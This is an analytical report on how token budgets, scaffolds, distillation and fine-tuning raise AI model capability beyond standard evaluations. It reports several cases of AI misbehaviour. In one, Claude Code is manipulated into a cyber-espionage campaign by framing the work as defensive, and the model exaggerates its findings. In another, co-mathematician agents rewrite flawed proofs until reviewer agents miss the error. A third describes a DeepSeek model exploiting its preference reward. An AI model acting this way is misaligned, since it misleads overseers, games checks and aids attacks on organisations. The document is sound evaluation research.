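Larger budgets help models more on cyber tasks than on most others. McFadyen and colleagues ran six American models on five benchmarks outside cyber, with much larger budgets than evaluators usually allow. They worked out whether it was better to use the larger budget on one attempt or divide it among ten.

| Benchmark | Usual budget → larger budget (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget (points) | Success with one long attempt | Success with ten shorter attempts |
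|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

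The gains are averages over the six models, which differed widely, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. The programming gains were small mostly because the budgets were already large. AISI reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two programming benchmarks by about 25%.

On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and allowing more than 600 times as many added almost nothing. AISI's explanation is that extra computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written. A model that gives medical advice gets no such feedback. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that their single, simple scaffold may also have contributed.

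The large improvement from ten shorter attempts on HealthBench offers a way around this only if a good attempt can be reliably picked out. McFadyen and colleagues counted the ten attempts as a success if any one of them was good enough, which assumes perfect selection. They also scored the long attempts generously, by counting the best answer the model submitted at any point. When they counted the first or last answer instead, success rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Telling the model whether each answer was correct also made a big difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where the chance to submit further answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it.

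Dividing the token budget among several attempts can also leave each one too short. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten attempts did better than one only when the total budget was at least 23 million tokens. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

One long attempt by an agent ought to beat several fresh ones, since the agent can learn from its mistakes. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Slow Down*. They used tasks with no perfect answer, such as making a program run faster, so that they could track the agent's best result so far. Their baseline was the gain expected from independent attempts, which follows from simple probability. If one user makes n independent attempts and another makes m with the same model, each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first user has the best result with probability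 n/(n + m). Ten times as many attempts give odds of 10 to 1, or 400 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. Independent attempts therefore gain exactly 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, on any task where ties don't occur.

Liu and colleagues compared four commercial agents with this line, on 14 problems and with up to 100 million tokens per session. Several agents at first improved faster than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, but then they slowed down, and at the highest token limits all four were below the line on the combined results. From that stage on, starting a new session would have helped more than letting the agent continue. On one packing puzzle, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points, which means producing the better result about 82% of the time. They also beat ten short sessions by 355 points. The best human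 contestants in programming competitions kept improving for days without slowing down in this way, and eventually overtook the agents.

These results qualify the log-linear trend on AISI's range. An agent may improve steadily up to 100 million tokens and still use them inefficiently. If so, someone who divides the work better, or writes a scaffold that retains more information, could get further with the same token budget. The results also give reason to doubt that a rival can turn any amount of computing power into capability simply by letting one agent run.

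### Longer tasks and newer models

A fair test needs a larger token budget for longer tasks. AISI compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed, across 211 programming tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks. The two are related by a power law, tokens ≈ c × time^a, where c is a constant and AISI estimates the exponent a at roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long would need about 5 to 10 times as many tokens.

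AISI's own illustrations rise more steeply than this, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. With an exponent of 1, going from a minute to an hour would multiply the tokens by only 60. AISI describes the full analysis as forthcoming, and until it appears, the illustrations are best treated as rough orders of magnitude. The data also leave out tasks that no agent solved, and they vary widely around the trend.

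Even if the relationship is rough, a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. About 8% of AISI's shorter cyber tasks were solved only with budgets above 10 million tokens. No model finished "The Last Ones", an attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with less than 30 million. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete the whole attack.

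Raising the token budget helps newer models more than older ones. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the estimate for the most capable models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, so the measured pace of AI progress depends partly on the token budget testers choose.

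McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved on earlier generations by solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently on tasks within their reach, though they didn't always use fewer tokens. AISI's work with Irregular is consistent with this. Models released before November 2025 tended to level off earlier, while later ones could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI could not precisely separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, but the difference between models remained when it used the same type of scaffold.

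The advantage of newer models applies mainly to long attempts. On all five benchmarks in the table, newer models tended to gain less from dividing the budget among separate attempts, probably because they already solved more of the tasks in a single attempt. On 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, they did worse than their predecessors. An analyst who has measured how much a larger budget adds to last year's model therefore can't apply the same correction to this year's. The old correction will probably be too small for a long cyber task and may be too large for a set of short questions.

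## Scaffolds and tools: what the surrounding software adds

How much a model gets out of a large token budget depends partly on the scaffold, which runs the model in a cycle:

1. The scaffold puts together the model's input, which usually consists of instructions, a record of earlier steps and the latest result.
2. The model reasons about this input and proposes an action, such as running a command or opening a web page.
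3. The scaffold picks the action out of the model's text and carries it out.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the record, even if it is only an error message.
5. If the record has grown too long, the scaffold trims it. The cycle then starts again, unless the model has finished the task or the budget has run out.

The scaffold also affects how the model recovers from failure and how much computing power it uses, as *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out.

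Even the format of the input can affect performance. Johan Land, an independent researcher, built a system for ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) compared nine ways of writing the grids as text and found that a poor choice reduced performance by about 10%.

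Tools widen the range of actions a model can take. Google's AI co-mathematician is a scaffold in which several agents, all running on Gemini models, divide up a mathematical problem. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes several problems on which its tools helped. On a question about tilings, the system rewrote the core of the problem as a logic puzzle and solved it with an existing program. Gemini without the scaffold attempted a purely theoretical solution, which was far harder. It could also run code, but it had no lasting file system for developing and testing a larger program. On another problem, a literature search found the exact wording of the theorems the system needed. On a third, agents acting as reviewers found logical errors, which the system corrected.

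### ARC-AGI-3 under two harnesses

Trimming the record can change a score greatly. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and must discover by experiment what the controls do and how to win. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with a baseline from tests on about 500 people.

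In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on games that it keeps hidden from the public. It used two harnesses, another word for scaffolds, and published both sets of results on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the total cost at each setting for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
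|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best scores in each harness and come from different reasoning settings. With maximum reasoning effort in both harnesses, the difference is about 36 points.

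The two harnesses differ in what the model keeps between turns. In the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests. Like McFadyen and colleagues' scaffold, it uses compaction to summarise long conversations.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, explains why this matters, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After every action, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting messages. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth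 of the output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in this result and ran the test itself, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with it.

Extra computing power doesn't explain Astra's improvement. At maximum effort, the higher-scoring run cost about a third less. ARC Prize found that on the games Astra solved in both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, it used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster with the Provider Adapter. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum effort in the other harness.

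The exact size of the gain is less certain. ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run, without averaging, and Astra's Standard score was lower with low effort than with none. Because the Provider Adapter harness changes two things at once, the results also don't show how much each contributes.

### Which score is fair?

ARC Prize treats only the Standard results as directly comparable between companies, because every model gets the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that each company designed for its own models, so those features may cause differences in scores between companies. ARC Prize also wants to know whether a model can manage without such help, since it believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

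OpenAI objects that the same harness can handicap some models more than others. It trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and keeps that reasoning in its own products, so a harness that deletes it tests the model in conditions most users never meet. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted part of this argument. He rules out harnesses made specially for the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", which he considers acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

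The Standard score is better for ranking models from different companies under equal conditions. The higher score is a better starting point for estimating what a rival could do with Astra, because the rival would have no reason to delete the model's reasoning. The difference between the scores is an elicitation gap, since OpenAI had publicly recommended both settings in July. A tester who used only the Standard harness in September would have missed about 36 points that were already available.

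Mixing the two kinds of score makes progress look faster than it was. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that its own launch coverage made the same comparison without mentioning the difference in harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, so about 55 points of the 92-point gap came from the newer model and 37 from the change of harness. The split might have been different if ARC Prize had moved Sol to the Provider Adapter first.

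Outsiders testing a closed model depend on its owner for this kind of memory. ARC Prize cannot read Astra's private reasoning and can preserve it only through an OpenAI feature. Anyone running an open-weight model can read everything it writes and keep as much of it as the hardware allows.

### Systems built from many calls

Land's system and the AI co-mathematician are more elaborate than a single agent with a good memory. Comparing each with its underlying model gives a rough idea of what the extra structure adds, although both also use much more computing power.

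Land's system first produces up to 29 candidate solutions to each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. Some come from models given the grids as text, some from models given them as images, and some from models that write a program to transform them. If the early candidates agree, the system skips the rest to save money. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the candidates together with their reasoning, and each picks the two most likely answers. The system gives two points to each first choice and one to each second choice. It submits the two answers with the most points, because the benchmark allows two guesses.

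The system scored 72.9% on ARC Prize's hidden puzzles at $38.99 per puzzle, a record when ARC Prize announced it in February 2026. It used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3. GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9% at its highest reasoning setting, for $1.90 per puzzle, and Claude Opus 4.5 alone scored 37.6%. Land gives no score for Gemini 3 without a scaffold. He cites 54.0% as if it were Gemini 3 Pro's own score, but his table credits that result to a refinement system built by another company, Poetiq. The three-model system scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.2, the better of the two models with a score of their own, at about 20 times the cost. Failed calls to OpenAI's service probably inflated the bill, and Land's own run on the public puzzles cost about half as much.

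Only part of the gain came from better judging. The system solved 128 of the 167 test grids in the 120 public puzzles, and would have solved seven fewer by taking the most common answers instead of using the judges. For another 17 grids, at least one candidate was right but the judges did not choose it. Presenting each puzzle in different ways also helped. Of the 130 grids for which the system produced all 29 candidates, 15 had a correct candidate from only one of the three approaches, though the judges did not always choose it. A full run cost about $2,400, so Land mostly analysed the results of a single run. He did not test what GPT-5.2 would have scored with the same number of ordinary attempts, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the scaffold's design and how much from trying many times.

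The AI co-mathematician raises the same difficulty. Epoch AI tested it on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of problems that mathematicians wrote as short research projects. Epoch AI entered the problems itself, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work. The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), a record in May 2026. Its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had scored 19%.

Gemini had some help in scoring 19%, because Epoch AI's own scaffold let it run Python code. That scaffold also set a strict token limit, whereas the co-mathematician's only limit was 48 hours per problem. In a small test by McFadyen and colleagues, a larger budget raised other models' FrontierMath scores by about 12 points, so longer running time could account for a substantial part of the 29-point gain. The co-mathematician could also send proofs to Gemini Deep Think, which outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on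 Google's internal test.

Adding agents also introduces new kinds of failure. Zheng and colleagues found that when an agent could not repair a flawed argument, it sometimes kept rewriting the argument until the reviewing agents no longer detected the error. In other cases, the agents never agreed, and their reasoning got worse with each round of revisions. The co-mathematician also failed on two problems that earlier systems had solved. An elaborate scaffold can therefore raise the average score but fail some tasks that a simpler one would have completed.

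### Who can build a scaffold

Both systems use commercially available models without retraining them. Google employs large teams, but Land worked alone over several months, using AI tools to help write the code. Users can therefore raise a model's effective capability without the developer's help and, in at least one reported case, have done so without the developer's knowledge.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-1002 and assesses with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group built its own framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, adding a second scaffold to the one Anthropic had already built. The framework divided the long operation into small tasks for separate instances of the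 model, connected those instances to existing security tools and tracked progress between sessions. The operators also tricked the model by presenting the work as legitimate and defensive.

The campaign targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded against a handful. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The framework "focused on integration rather than novel capabilities", according to Anthropic, and relied mostly on freely available tools.

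This is the company's own account, and it gives no technical evidence that would let outsiders check who was responsible. It also doesn't compare the framework with Claude Code alone, so the size of the gain is unknown. The model exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

An assessment of Chinese models would have missed this capability because the model was American. A state can use its rival's best closed models for as long as it avoids detection, and any scaffold it builds may later work with another model. Still, because the model was closed, Anthropic was able to notice the activity, ban the accounts and notify the affected organisations.

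### Do stronger models need less scaffolding?

If better models gain less from scaffolds, the room for hidden improvement should shrink over time. Programming benchmarks offer some support for this. In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues tested two models on the original SWE-bench, the larger set behind SWE-bench Verified. In the older method, software found relevant files and the model wrote a correction in one go. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3% of the tasks this way and Claude 3 Opus solved 3.8%. With a new scaffold that let the models search the code, edit files and run tests, GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.5% and Claude 3 Opus solved 10.5%. The new scaffold added about 11 points for GPT-4 Turbo and 7 for Claude 3 Opus, which reversed their order. Within either scaffold, the two models differed by only 2 or 3 points.

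Most of the progress since then must have come from elsewhere. Using one simple scaffold, the recent models that McFadyen and colleagues tested solved about two thirds of the tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The models still needed the scaffold to run commands. On ARC-AGI-2, too, newer models had already narrowed the gap with Land's system, at a fraction of its cost, by the time he published. He thinks the advantage of such systems over their best single model will probably keep shrinking. Developers also build successful scaffold features into their products, as OpenAI did with compaction.

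The results on ARC-AGI-3 fit this pattern less neatly. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction added 25 points for Sol and about 36 for Astra, the stronger model. The two tests used different games, so the comparison is loose, and Astra might have gained more if its score had not nearly reached 100%. *Schema* (2026) reports even larger gains on the public games, where a custom scaffold raised the scores of four configurations from 1.2–20.2% in the basic harness to 86.1–99.2%. Strong models can evidently still gain a great deal when the basic harness lacks something they need, such as memory or the ability to run code.

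Weak models sometimes cannot use a scaffold. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tested a Qwen model, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, on 100 puzzles it had not seen. The model solved 31 in a plain loop with no memory, but only 18 in a more elaborate harness. A tester who assumes that more software is always better could therefore underrate a weak model, and should also try a simple loop.

### Gains that do not transfer

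A scaffold made for one benchmark may contain much of the solution. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* argues that if engineers study every failure and adjust the software by hand, the improvement comes from the engineers' understanding, and the system is no better at adapting. The Decoder reports an extreme case from tests with Duke University on ARC-AGI-3. With a handmade scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the scaffold was designed for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

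*Continual-ARC* found a similar limit even when a model wrote the material. A stronger model worked through a long series of puzzles with expert guidance and solved 98% of them. The Qwen model then received the stronger model's programs and notes but did not measurably improve on new puzzles, although their rules used the same basic operations.

Other gains carry over to new tasks. Land's system scored 94.5% on the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, an easier benchmark in the same format, although he had used none of its puzzles during development. Compaction isn't specific to any game, and OpenAI also uses it for programming and ordinary conversation. Chollet's distinction between special harnesses and general settings is therefore a useful first guide to which gains will transfer.

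A defence ministry that cares about one kind of operation may not mind if a gain doesn't transfer to other tasks. It can pay engineers to build a scaffold for that operation, and the result is the same whether the insight came from them or from the model. However, it has to repeat much of the work for each new task, and skilled engineering is harder to scale up than token use. A large gain on one benchmark is therefore evidence that a determined user could achieve something similar on a task it has studied closely, but weak evidence that the model has improved in general.

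Training can also make a model better at using its scaffold. *Continual-ARC* trained the Qwen model on a stronger model's actions, and Qwen then solved between 47 and 52 of the new puzzles in the harness that had previously held it back. With expert guidance but no training, it had solved at most 33. The training taught it to operate the harness and also made it better at the puzzles themselves.

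## Fine-tuning: what further training adds after release

Unlike larger token budgets and better scaffolds, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. A laboratory can train the model on examples of good answers, or let it attempt tasks and reward the attempts that succeed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek alternated between the two methods when it built its reasoning model R1.

### Learning from examples

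Supervised fine-tuning uses inputs that are each paired with the answer the model should give. The training software feeds the model an input and the beginning of the answer, then measures the probability the model assigns to the answer's next token. It adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable, then repeats the process. Original training works the same way, but on far more text.

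*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a set of about 800,000 training examples averaging roughly 5,400 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. Two or three passes through the set come to 9 to 13 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek had trained the underlying model.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes fine-tuning cheaper still. Researchers add small matrices to the model's layers instead of retraining the entire model (Cheung, 2024, *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*). For example, a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix contains 25 million weights, while two added matrices of 5,000 by 8 and 8 by 5,000 contain 80,000 in total, about 0.3% as many.

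### Learning from tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning needs no model answers, only a way of scoring what the model writes. DeepSeek's version works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question. DeepSeek used 16.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The software compares each answer with the rest of the group by calculating its advantage, A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.
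4. It shifts the weights so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more probable and those in the other answers less so. Limits on the size of the change keep the model close to its earlier version.
5. The cycle starts again with new questions.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect on the weights. But if all 16 are wrong, they get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them about how to solve the problem. With a 2% chance of success per answer, that happens about 72% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the main difficulty as searching a huge space of possible answers when rewards are rare.

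Reinforcement learning takes more compute than learning from examples because the model has to write all the answers itself. In DeepSeek's main run, the model wrote 512 answers in each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million in total.

The method works best where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, points out that the program gives the same score every time and takes almost no compute to run. For open-ended writing, developers usually train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and the first model can learn to exploit the second's errors. This happened in one DeepSeek run, where the reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

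### From V3 to R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Both come from V3-Base, a base model that had finished its original training but had not yet learned to follow instructions. V3 is the ordinary chat version. To make R1, DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning to V3-Base without any examples, and called the result R1-Zero.

On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, the share of problems solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during that run. However, R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek had R1-Zero write solutions to thousands of problems, kept the correct and readable ones, had people and other models tidy them up, and used the results as examples to start R1's training. DeepSeek then ran two rounds of reinforcement learning, with supervised fine-tuning on the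 800,000 examples between them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that DeepSeek used program-checked rewards before introducing preference rewards because early reasoning skills are fragile.

| Benchmark | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 90.2% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
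| CNMO 2024 (Chinese competition mathematics) | 43.2% | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions on format) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |

The gains are largest on the kinds of task DeepSeek trained for. It applied little reinforcement learning to software repair, because running the tests takes a long time, and the score rose by only 7 points. Some training stages also offset gains from others. R1-Zero did better than the finished R1 on the Chinese competition, so the released model was not the best DeepSeek had produced from those weights in every subject.

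DeepSeek ran these tests itself. It removed training texts that shared long word sequences with the test questions, but it acknowledges that this cannot catch paraphrases and that benchmarks from before 2024 may be contaminated. CNMO 2024 is safer evidence because DeepSeek collected V3-Base's training data before the competition, and the gain there was still 36 points. Part of the improvement comes from inference compute, since R1-Zero learned to write far longer answers. Its score and the length of its answers both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length during training.

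The whole process took 147,000 hours of chip time. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, it cost $294,000, including $202,000 for R1-Zero. The total is about 5% of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek quoted for training V3. That is well above the typical 1% in Davidson and colleagues' survey, but many organisations could still afford it. The total excludes salaries, V3's training and the earlier experiments on a smaller model.

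An analyst who judged those weights by V3's December scores would have underestimated their AIME score a month later by 40 points. The analyst could have seen that a gain of this size was likely, because OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had already scored 79.2%. It was much harder to know that DeepSeek could match o1 so soon, since OpenAI had not published its method.

### Does the training add ability?

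R1-Zero may have learned to solve problems that V3-Base could not, or to solve reliably those that V3-Base solved only occasionally. If training only makes existing ability reliable, an evaluator could estimate the most a trained model could solve by giving the base model many attempts at each problem and counting the problems it solves at least once.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better than the original models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

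Training can raise a model's average score while reducing the number of problems it can ever solve. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. Its average single-attempt score is 5%, but with 100 attempts at each problem it will very likely solve all ten. After training, it succeeds 90% of the time on six of the problems and never on the other four. Its single-attempt score has risen to 54%, but it can no longer solve more than six. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in one training run, where the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

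With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics questions, the base model had solved 25 of the hardest, and for 24 of these at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The programming results support the same conclusion, because code has to pass every test and is almost impossible to get right by luck. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, as expected if it could have written them itself, but they checked this on only two problems.

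DeepSeek partly agrees, concluding that base models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power bring it out. It also notes that V3-Base's original training included a great deal of written-out reasoning, so the model could produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from.

The case for a permanent ceiling is weaker. The models that Yue and colleagues compared in mathematics had at most 32 billion parameters, against V3's 671 billion, and they answered each question in one turn, without tools or feedback. Generating 32 answers per question during training instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still eventually overtook the trained model. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would change the result. They suggest that better exploration and tasks that give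 the model feedback on its actions might produce new abilities, as reinforcement learning has done in games such as Go.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite. A curriculum introduces problems in a planned order, which could plausibly get a model past the ceiling. The model learns nothing from a group of 16 failed attempts at a hard problem, but success on easier problems also changes its weights, which may raise its chance of solving the hard one from zero to a level high enough for training to build on.

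The most informative test would be a task at which the base model almost always fails. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) comes close. A model had to write programs in Dafny, a language whose software checks mathematically that a program meets its specification. Because full success was rare, the training gave rewards in stages for code that built correctly and code that passed verification. The base model's average reward on held-out problems was 0.022. Training quickly raised the reward, but results on the held-out problems fell behind those on the training problems, a sign that the model was fitting the problems it had practised on. The paper cautions that higher rewards alone do not establish better verification ability, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

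If Yue and colleagues are right, an evaluator with open weights can use the base model's score over many attempts as an upper limit on what this one method can achieve. A base model that solves 70 of 100 problems within 256 attempts might solve 70 in a single attempt after training, but not 90. A rival could still improve a lot within that limit. For the six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, the trained model's single-attempt score remained more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts. A better algorithm could close much of that gap without giving the model any new abilities.

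If longer or better-designed training does add ability, the base model sets no such limit. A rival's gains would then depend on how much computing power it uses for training and how many tasks it can check automatically. Yue and colleagues' evidence is fairly strong for short problems and the training methods of early 2025, but it's a poor basis for assuming that no later method will do better.

For many users, the distinction between gaining a new ability and using an existing one more reliably matters little in practice, because a rare right answer is no use to someone who can't tell it from the wrong ones. Training needs checkable problems, but the trained model can then answer similar questions that nobody can check. Reliability matters even more in long tasks. If an operation has 32 steps and the model gets only one try at each, a 50% chance of success per step gives it about one chance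 in four billion of finishing. At 95% per step, the chance is 19%. An agent that can retry failed steps would do better in both cases. Even so, a model that can already perform each step separately might need further training before it can complete the whole operation.

### Distillation

A model can also learn from a stronger one, as Orca did from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In this method, called distillation, the developer sends many questions to the stronger model, or teacher, removes bad answers where it can, and uses the rest for supervised fine-tuning of its own model, the student. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student learns to reason in a similar way. The developer needs only the teacher's text, so it can distil a closed model through the service its owner sells.

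DeepSeek used the 800,000 examples from R1's training to fine-tune six smaller open-weight models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. Yue and colleagues tested one of the fine-tuned Qwen models. It clearly outperformed its base model however many attempts both had, unlike the version trained by reinforcement learning. A capability ceiling estimated from the base model therefore doesn't hold for an owner who can fine-tune it on examples from a stronger model.

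In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory published in September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. They allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the model that UK AISI and CAISI tested in July. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies also say that Z.AI distilled reasoning from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

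The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions by buying access through grey-market intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", and spread their requests over pools of premium accounts. Distillation itself is a common and legitimate technique. The agencies object to the scale, the concealment and the breach of the American companies' terms of use.

The alleged "billions of tokens" could make up a complete fine-tuning set, since R1's whole set of examples contained 4.3 billion. But the quantity doesn't show how much a student model improved. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models it says DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after R1. The list therefore can't describe only the original R1, though it may include later versions with the same name.

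The Chinese government has rejected the accusations. In CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the American statements a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI, and a Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the accusations unfounded. CNN also asked DeepSeek and Alibaba for comment but reported no reply from either.

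In the R1 paper, DeepSeek had already said that it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that it had not deliberately included text generated by OpenAI's models in the final phase of that training. It acknowledged that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. Because these statements cover only the base model's original training, they don't answer the agencies' claim about the data DeepSeek used later.

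Each side has an interest in its own version. American companies want protection from cheaper competitors. Anthropic, one of those companies, had earlier accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Chinese officials want to present the country's progress as its own.

If the allegations are broadly true, estimates based on a rival's chips or spending will be too low, because some of the computation ran in American data centres. The agencies likewise call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. The rival's progress would also depend partly on continued access to the models it distils. The agencies recommend that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which could make the resulting training data worse without the distillers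 noticing.

### ChatBIT and the military use of Llama

A state's institutions can also fine-tune a model from another country if its weights are public. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report, describes a paper by six Chinese researchers who built ChatBIT by fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama for dialogue and questions on military subjects. Two of the researchers' three institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. Meta's terms forbid military use, and the company called the army's use of its models unauthorised, but it had few means of enforcing those terms because the weights were public.

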